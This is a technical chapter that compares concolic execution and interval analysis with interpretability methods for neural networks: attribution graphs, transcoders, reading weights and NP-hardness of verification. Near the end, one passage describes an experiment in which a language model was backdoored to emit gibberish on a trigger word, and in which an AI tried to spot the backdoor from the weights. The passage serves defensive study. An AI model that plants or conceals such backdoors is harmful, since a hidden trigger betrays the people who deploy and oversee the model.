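| Line | Value | Formula | Condition recorded |
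|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 5 | $a$ | |
| 2 | r2 = 7 | $b$ | |
| 3 | r4 = 14 | $2b$ | |
| 4 | r3 = 0 | 0 | |
| 5 | no jump | | $a > 3$ |
| 6 | r3 = 14 | $2b$ | |
| 7 | r5 = 12 | $a + b$ | |
| 8 | output 14 | $2b$ | |

The recorded conditions form the path condition, which here is just $a > 3$. Every input that satisfies it takes the same path. So this one run shows that P outputs twice its second input whenever its first input is above 3.

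To explore another path, the tool negates a condition and passes the result to a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula. For $a \le 3$, the solver might return 0. Running P on (0, 7) gives the output 0 under the condition $a \le 3$, so the two runs together describe P on every input. The second run also reveals the implicit flow that basic taint rules miss, because its path condition depends on the first input even though line 6 never executes.

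On a path with several branches, the tool keeps the conditions that come before the one it negates. If a run records $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, a solution of

$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \neg c_3$$

follows the old path as far as the third branch and then leaves it. Twenty independent branches already allow about a million paths, so tools can rarely explore all of a large program.

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen introduced this approach for C programs in 2005 with DART, which starts from random inputs. Sen, Marinov and Agha's CUTE, also from 2005, extended it to inputs containing pointers and linked data structures. SAGE, which Godefroid, Levin and Molnar presented in 2008, works on x86 machine code. It traces a program as it reads a file, then negates each condition on the path separately, so one slow trace yields many new test files.

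### Borrowing values from the run

Some conditions are too hard to solve directly. Suppose a program tests whether $a$ equals hash($b$), where the hash function scrambles its input and is hard to describe with a formula. When the program runs with $a = 5$ and $b = 7$, the test fails, and the tool records that hash(7) is 912. The tool can then keep $b$ at 7, replace hash($b$) with 912 and solve $a = 912$. The program takes the other branch when it runs with $a = 912$ and $b = 7$.

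The substitution makes the problem solvable, but 912 is correct only when $b$ is 7, so the tool should add $b = 7$ to the path condition. Otherwise, the solver may later change $b$ and produce an input that takes an unexpected path. Tools can detect this by running each new input and comparing its path with the predicted one.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its graphs from learned features. These come from a transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. A transcoder imitates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single activation.

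They use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

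JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Model | Features in largest transcoder | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
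| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction produces the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. Errors build up because each layer works from the imperfect output of the layers before it.

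Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. The single-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

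### Fixing the model to one prompt

A replacement model that picks a different token from the original model on half the test prompts is an unreliable guide to how the original reached any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add a constant to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the true output in that run and the prediction.

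The local replacement model then matches the original model's outputs on that prompt exactly. The added constants force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The outputs would match even if the transcoders always predicted zero, because the constants would then supply each MLP's entire output.

With these values fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

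$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^\top J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read the stream. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ contains the derivatives of the stream at the target's layer and position with respect to the stream where the source writes. Researchers compute it with the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs held constant, so it adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

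Suppose a target has three incoming edges. A feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, a feature with activation 2 and weight −0.4 contributes −0.8, and an error node contributes 0.3, for a total of 1.0. If the threshold is 0.9, the target is active, but without the error node the total would be 0.7 and the target would be inactive. The analyst can't trace the error node's contribution any further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

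### Pruning a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. If X supplies half of the scaled input to the answer and Y supplies 40% of the input to X, the path from Y through X has a strength of 0.2. Taking absolute values means that two contributions can both rank as influential even if they cancel.

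By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The next table gives the results of different settings for one prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, counting anything pruned as an error.

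| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. On another prompt, this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with single-layer transcoders, although completeness was almost the same for both.

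### An invented acronym

One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers grouped the three features by hand into one "supernode".

The simplified graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" for a D at the start. These features activate others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent being in an acronym that already has its N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

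They tested these paths by intervening in the original model. For each supernode, they multiplied the features' activations by −1 and measured the effects. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" barely affected the answer at this strength, but affected it more when they multiplied its activation by −5.

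These tests are less strict than they may seem. The researchers held attention patterns fixed during the intervention and chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer. Under these conditions, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The informative results are those for effects that travel through several features.

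Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also changed the stream in the original and local replacement models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but they agreed much less after further layers.

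### What a path condition adds

Concolic execution and attribution graphs both give a simple account of one run by fixing parts of it, but only concolic execution also gives a path condition, which describes the inputs for which the account holds. For example, on (5, 7), the attention head that computes G, the smooth version of P, puts almost all its attention on the position holding 14. With this pattern fixed, the graph has an edge of almost 14 from the second input and no edge from the first. On (2, 7), the attention weight on that position is fixed close to 0, so the edge from the second input nearly disappears.

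Each graph is accurate for its own prompt, but neither includes the condition that the first input must be above or below about 3.5. Query-key attributions can restore the missing link to the first input, but they don't show how far that input can change before the explanation no longer holds.

Holding the attention fixed can also remove the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

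Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to "execution traces" in a review of the method. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds two numbers in general.

### Activation patterns as path conditions

Some networks do have an exact equivalent of a path condition. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, so it behaves like a small if-statement. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons:

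$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_0 - 3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_0), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

On (5, 7) both neurons are on and output 2, so $y$ is 6. Dropping the two max functions gives $y = 2(x_0 - 3) + (x_1 - x_0) = x_0 + x_1 - 6$. This formula holds for every input that keeps both neurons on. The full set of patterns is:

| Neurons on | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | $x_0 > 3$ and $x_1 > x_0$ | $x_0 + x_1 - 6$ |
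| first only | $x_0 > 3$ and $x_1 \le x_0$ | $2x_0 - 6$ |
| second only | $x_0 \le 3$ and $x_1 > x_0$ | $x_1 - x_0$ |
| neither | $x_0 \le 3$ and $x_1 \le x_0$ | 0 |

An analyst can explore these cases as a concolic tool would. For example, negating $x_0 > 3$ and keeping $x_1 > x_0$ gives inputs such as (2, 7), where the output is 5. The method also works for deeper networks. As long as the pattern in the first layer stays the same, the input to each second-layer neuron is a linear function of the original inputs, so each of these neurons adds a linear inequality.

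The conditions get long as networks grow. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If they were ReLUs, the pattern for one token would consist of 36,864 inequalities, whereas P's path condition has one. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function instead, so they have no exact on-off pattern. With ReLUs, a small change to the input may cross one of these boundaries, and the number of possible patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

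A local replacement model has a similar condition. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) points out that the model is linear, apart from constant terms, once the set of active features is fixed. A graph could therefore come with a list of inequalities requiring each active feature to stay above its threshold and each inactive one to stay below. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the list would contain 10 million inequalities per token.

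Even that list would cover only the local replacement model, in which the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and errors are constants, like the 912 that replaced hash($b$). For the condition to be valid for the original model, an analyst would have to add a requirement that all these quantities keep their values, which almost any change to the prompt would violate.

### Features that stayed off

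The inequalities for inactive features matter because a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If a known name wrongly suppresses them, the model may invent an answer. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it omits the refusal the model would otherwise have given.

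The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for inactive features that would turn on if the analyst removed one active feature. This would resemble negating one condition in a path. However, a solver finds a real input for the new path, whereas removing a feature may put the model into a state that no prompt produces.

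### Open-source graphs

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that builds, displays and tests these graphs. It needs only one prompt, unlike circuit searches that require a set of prompts and a metric. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. One backward pass gives all the edges into a node.

The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. It does this partly by leaving the large decoder matrices on disk until it uses them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has a version that requires no code. According to Lindsey and colleagues, people had generated over 7,000 graphs there by the time of their review.

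Independent reimplementations have reproduced many of the original findings. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 2B activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. But Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important steps.

### Faithfulness in image models

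Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that interact through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it covers far less than the whole image.

For targets in the image stream, features accounted for 46% of the input in the pruned graph, not counting constant terms. Error nodes accounted for 30%, and the initial image noise and prompt embeddings together accounted for 12%. Pruning removed the rest. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84%.

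The graphs also changed during a single generation. In graphs for image features, the text stream's share of total edge strength fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Interventions supported this result. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the text stream during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

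Another experiment tested whether the graph helps in choosing what to change. FLUX tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose in different ways. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged the results for eight prompts:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
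|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| red and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-point lead over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was destroying the object less often.

The evidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is weaker. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "This is the planet" with pictures of Mars and Earth. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars on the Mars picture and activated those found for Earth, later features and the output changed to match Earth.

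The researchers ran this test on a model whose MLP layers had been replaced with transcoders, so it doesn't show that the original Gemma would respond the same way. They also judged the results by inspection. They note that finding circuits by hand takes so much effort that quantitative evaluation is difficult.

### From one prompt to its neighbours

An attribution graph has no path condition, so researchers have to find by experiment which other prompts it applies to. Some results suggest that this range can be narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 with a prompt about a war that began in 1711. One feature they found is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, so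 a graph for 1711 might not help with 1780.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for 100 prompts on each of four concepts, including toxicity and sentiment. These graphs explain the score of a linear probe rather than the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

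This suggests a shared core, but the comparison is lenient. A feature that appears on very few prompts can't predict much across all of them, so the best predictors would probably be more common than average even without a shared core. Two graphs can also share a feature but connect it to different nodes.

Mazur and colleagues tested transfer more directly. From a graph for "a baseball bat on a table", they took five features active on the words "baseball bat" and five related ones active on words such as "glove". They then suppressed the same features on 16 prompts. In 87.5% of images, suppressing the related features left an object of the right shape but removed what made it recognisable. Suppressing the features active on the words "baseball bat" did so in 27.1%. The choice of features therefore transferred, but the researchers didn't test whether the graph's edge weights did.

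Such transfer can fail without warning, as it did in the colour experiment. With the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images, probably because redness helps make a strawberry recognisable.

Researchers can check every case for small additions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers ending in 5, which combines with an estimate of about 92 to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98.

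The intermediate feature is there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers before applying its threshold, so its inputs satisfy

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

If the feature is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

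Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This shows exactly when each feature is active, though only for those prompts. It also revealed mistakes in their earlier labels. They had labeled a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as one for any sum ending in 5 when they had only examples of ordinary text to work from.

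## Reading a program or a network without running it

Concolic execution and attribution graphs both start from a run on one input. Static analysis of code or weights can cover every input at once, but for a network the results can quickly become too vague to use.

### Intervals in program P

Interval analysis is a simple form of abstract interpretation that keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value. Suppose both inputs of program P are bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The analysis gives:

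| Line | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | r1 in [0, 255] |
| 2 | r2 in [0, 255] |
| 3 | r4 in [0, 510] |
| 4 | r3 in [0, 0] |
| 5, no jump | r1 in [4, 255] |
| 5, jump | r1 in [0, 3] |
| 6 | r3 in [0, 510] |
| 7, after merging | r3 in [0, 510], r5 in [0, 510] |
| 8 | output in [0, 510] |

Two paths meet at line 7. On one, r3 is 0, and on the other it is between 0 and 510, so the merged interval is [0, 510]. These bounds can't be tightened, because P outputs 0 on (0, 0) and 510 on (4, 255). But the interval also contains odd numbers, which P never outputs, and it doesn't show that the output is 0 whenever the first input is 3 or less.

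An analyst can recover that last fact by repeating the analysis with r1 limited to [0, 3]. Line 6 is then unreachable and the output is exactly 0. The same approach works for G, the smooth version of P. Its gate is between 0 and 1, so its output for byte inputs is also between 0 and 510. If the first input is at most 3, the gate is at most 0.0067, and the output can't exceed 3.4 whatever the second byte is.

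### Intervals in a network

To apply interval analysis to a network, suppose a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper bound, and a negative weight when its input is at the lower bound. The results therefore lie between

$$\max(W,0)\,l + \min(W,0)\,u + b \quad\text{and}\quad \max(W,0)\,u + \min(W,0)\,l + b$$

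A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. Researchers call this interval-bound propagation.

We can try it on the two neurons from the previous section, with a second layer added:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_0 - 3), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_0), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\,2h_1 + h_2 - 15)$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the results are:

| Quantity | Interval found | True range |
|---|---|---|
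| $h_1$ | [0, 7] | [0, 7] |
| $h_2$ | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| $2h_1 + h_2$ | [0, 24] | [0, 14] |
| $h_3$ | [0, 9] | always 0 |

The first layer's intervals are exact. The error arises in the sum, because $h_1$ reaches 7 only when $x_0$ is 10, and $h_2$ reaches 10 only when $x_0$ is 0. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on $x_0$, so the analysis adds two maximums that can't occur together and fails to show that $h_3$ never fires. Any later layer would start from the false range [0, 9] and might widen it further.

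Splitting the input range can tighten the bounds. If we cut the range of $x_0$ into ten pieces of width 1 and analyse each separately, the largest upper bound for $2h_1 + h_2$ is 15. The input to $h_3$ is then never above 0, which proves that the neuron never fires. But cutting 20 inputs into ten pieces each would give $10^{20}$ cases, and the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions.

Removing a neuron like $h_3$ is safe on every input in the range, and proving this kind of claim is one of 42 tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which tests how well language models can work with another network's weights. The easiest version of the task uses a network with three hidden layers, and the next uses one with nine. To stop models from solving tasks by trial and error, the benchmark monitors their calculations for forbidden forward passes, but it allows interval-bound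 propagation as a form of analysis. The five language models tested scored 0.18 to 0.24 out of 1 on the group of tasks that includes these proofs. That group also covers other kinds of compression, so the scores don't measure how hard the proofs are by themselves.

### Tables of attention

Weights can also show what a component would do with each possible token. The simplest case is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, the kind with which Elhage and colleagues began. Ignoring position information and normalisation, the stream at each position is just the token's embedding. For a head whose current token has embedding $e_b$ and an earlier token with embedding $e_a$, the two relevant quantities are

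$$\text{score} = e_b^\top W_{QK}\,e_a, \qquad \text{effect on logits} = W_U W_{OV}\,e_a$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The first gives the attention score for the pair, and the second gives what the head would add to each logit if it attended only to the earlier token. Both depend only on the weights, so an analyst can tabulate them for every token before running the model.

For example, suppose the text so far is "Paris is in". A head at "in" has a score of 4 with "Paris" and 0 with "is" and with itself. According to the second table, "Paris" adds 3 to the logit of "France" when it gets all the attention. Softmax gives "Paris" a weight of 0.965, so the head adds about 2.9. A second token with a score of 4 would roughly halve that amount, so the analyst also needs to know which tokens occur together.

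In deeper models, attention heads read a residual stream that earlier layers have changed. An analyst can multiply more matrices to follow chains of heads, but the number of chains grows with each layer. MLP layers are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes what they do on every input.

### Large weights that never matter

Ameisen and colleagues faced a related problem when they tried to read their replacement model without a prompt. One feature can influence another directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. Only the direct route has a weight that is the same on every input:

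$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

This is a virtual weight between two features, based on everything that the source $s$ writes before the target $t$ reads the stream.

One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games. This is called interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions have to overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if no text ever activates both.

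Training does little to remove such a weight. Suppose a feature for legal terms has a weight of 0.8 to the game-name feature. When its activation is 2, it adds 1.6 to the game-name feature's input. If other features active in legal text subtract 3, the game-name feature stays below its threshold and outputs 0 with or without the connection, so the weight doesn't affect the model's predictions for legal text. It is like a false edge in Mirrorball's control-flow graph, except that an unusual prompt might still activate both features.

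### Using activations to narrow the result

Ameisen and colleagues reduced the interference by combining the weights with activations recorded on a large sample of text. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations, the adjusted weight is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sample. Suppose the target has activations of 2, 0, 4 and 0 at four tokens. Source A has activations of 3, 0, 3 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, while source B has activations of 0, 5, 0 and 5 and a weight of 5. The adjusted weight is 1.5 for A and 0 for B, although B's original weight was ten times as large. For the game-name feature, this adjustment filtered out many unrelated concepts and kept sensible connections, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

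The adjustment introduces its own errors. Some extremely small weights get high adjusted values because the features they connect are often active together. The adjustment can also hide inhibition. A source feature that always switches its target off is never active at the same time as the target, so its adjusted weight is 0, the same as for interference. The features for known names that suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features could disappear this way.

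Researchers can also study only the features that are active on one kind of prompt. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most of the weights between these features were interpretable without any adjustment. The weights connected features for single numbers to features for pairs of digits, and those to features for the sum. This gave a more general version of the circuit they had found for 36 + 59.

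Traces can narrow a static analysis of a binary in a similar way. If an analysis allows 40 destinations for an indirect call and a thousand runs reach only two, an analyst would study those two first, though the other 38 remain possible.

Observations can also suggest a condition that the analyst then uses in a proof. Suppose $x_0$ was between 8 and 10 in every recorded run of the small ReLU network. If the analyst assumes this range, interval analysis narrows the bounds on $2h_1 + h_2$ from 0 and 24 to 10 and 16. The new bounds hold for every input that meets the condition, recorded or not. Ameisen and colleagues' adjusted weights give no such guarantee, because they are averages over the sample.

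### Networks with a known program

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on Tracr networks. The program each network runs is known, so researchers can also use them to test how well someone reads weights. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles programs written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. A RASP program might calculate the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One step marks each token with 1 or 0, and another averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the first step into an MLP layer and the second into an attention head. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a reader can separate the variables much as an analyst separates registers.

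Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators announced on 2 November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify and edit other networks from their weights, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The model also wrote a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, setting the weights in a single reply without tools or training.

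Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested these claims in a three-day project, described in the Alan Turing Institute note *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the original. The networks Astra wrote for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game averaged 515. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra can't simply have recalled a known network.

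Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to decompile one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python. The models had the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

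The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. In another test, the models had no information about the game. They still produced programs that matched the network, and they worked out that its inputs form a 10 × 10 grid.

The weights help explain why this was possible. The original Breakout network had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 were not zero, and it used only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. Goworek and colleagues compared written networks with one trained by PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning:

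| Network | Weights set | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Large weights can turn smooth units into switches. For example, if a sigmoid unit $\sigma(w(x - 0.5))$ has an input $x$ of either 0 or 1 and $w = 200$, its output is practically 0 or 1, so an analyst can replace the unit with an if-statement. With $w = 0.08$, the output moves only from 0.49 to 0.51, and the unit's effect depends on how later layers combine it with many others.

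Astra's decision units had weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switched fully on or off, so the decompiled programs matched the network even on boards that cannot occur in a game. Opus's own Breakout network had decision units with weights of only 3 or −3, and exact rules for that network worked only on boards that can occur in a game.

Language models wrote all the decompiled networks. A short program can play Breakout well, but no short program recognises handwritten digits well, and Astra's networks for that task were right only 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time.

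### Networks that come from training

Goworek and colleagues also tested how well the models could read networks trained from scratch. Astra and Opus correctly named the game for all the original game-playing networks, but most of the evidence was in the first layer. Each input represents one kind of object in one cell of the board. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the weights from that input stay close to their small starting values. A simple map of weight sizes therefore shows where each kind of object appeared. In Breakout, for example, it shows the paddle along the bottom row.

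The researchers trained networks on three other games to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. In Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes, and the player hits one by choosing "do nothing" while standing on it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship. Astra found the moving hazards but never noticed that the ship was firing them. It did better on a shooting game. In one of three runs, it saw that the player never left the middle row and inferred that the "up" and "down" actions must fire shots.

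Reading the weights gave a complete account where few weights were nonzero and the units behaved like switches. Ordinary training produces neither property, although researchers can train networks to be sparse. In the trained games, Astra mostly found where things were and missed how they worked.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a similar limit for image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Without tools, Opus 5.5 made accurate deductions from the first and last layers. In one classifier trained on ten kinds of image, it correctly found that the output weights separated four classes, the vehicles, from the other six, the animals. When the researcher moved the vehicle classes to different output numbers, Opus found the new groups but still named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were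 wrong.

In a satellite image classifier, Opus noticed that a feature it read as "dark green" favoured one output and concluded that the output meant "frog", when it actually meant trees. The paper found no evidence that Opus traced the middle layers, but most conditions were run only once, and there may be too many weights to follow by hand.

Numerical tools can help in reading trained networks. On WeightBench's ten reading tasks, which include finding induction heads in transformers without running them, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. These tasks mostly involve identifying a network's purpose or locating a known mechanism, which is easier than reconstructing its whole program.

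Identifying a suspicious network is also easier than explaining it. Goworek and colleagues trained two language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one so that it would write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Astra, reading the weights as plain text without running any code, picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts. It noticed that the embeddings of some very rare tokens had changed during training, and it took those tokens to be the trigger. But those tokens probably came from the gibberish in the training data, and Astra never found the real trigger. When the poisoning happened in a short extra round of training, Astra chose correctly seven times out of ten, which could easily be chance.

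## Why a forward pass without loops or branches is still hard to analyse

Many questions about binaries are undecidable because a program may loop forever. A dense transformer's forward pass has no loops, so it avoids this problem, but it is still hard to analyse.

Without loops, the questions become decidable. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so someone with unlimited time could answer any question about its outputs by running every possible prompt. But there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens, and no known shortcut works in every case.

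### Easy to check, hard to solve

A Boolean circuit is a simple model of computation without loops. Its wires carry 0 or 1, and its gates compute AND, OR or NOT. Any program that runs for a limited number of steps can be unrolled into such a circuit, with one copy of the processor's logic for each step. Circuits without loops can therefore be as complicated as anything a computer does in a limited time.

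The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any input makes a Boolean circuit output 1. Checking a proposed input takes one run, but a circuit with 100 input bits has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

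Verifying a neural network is just as hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered networks of ReLU neurons and asked whether an input within given limits can produce an output within given limits. They proved that this is NP-complete by showing how to turn a logical formula into a network. Take the formula

$$(a \lor b \lor \neg c) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b \lor \neg c)$$

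where each variable is 0 or 1. The network computes "not $a$" as $1 - a$. For a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, it computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0 and 1, both clauses are true and the output is 2. If all three are 1, the second clause is false and the output is 1. Asking whether the output can reach 2 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula can be true. The same construction works for any number of three-term clauses, so a fast verifier for ReLU networks would also solve a well-known NP-complete problem.

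The proof also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so even a contradictory formula appears to be true. The check that Katz and colleagues add for this purpose doesn't work as printed, because it accepts 0.5. It is easy to repair by requiring that

$$\max(0,\; 2x - 1) + \max(0,\; 1 - 2x) = 1$$

Between 0 and 1, this holds only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, so the conclusion still stands.

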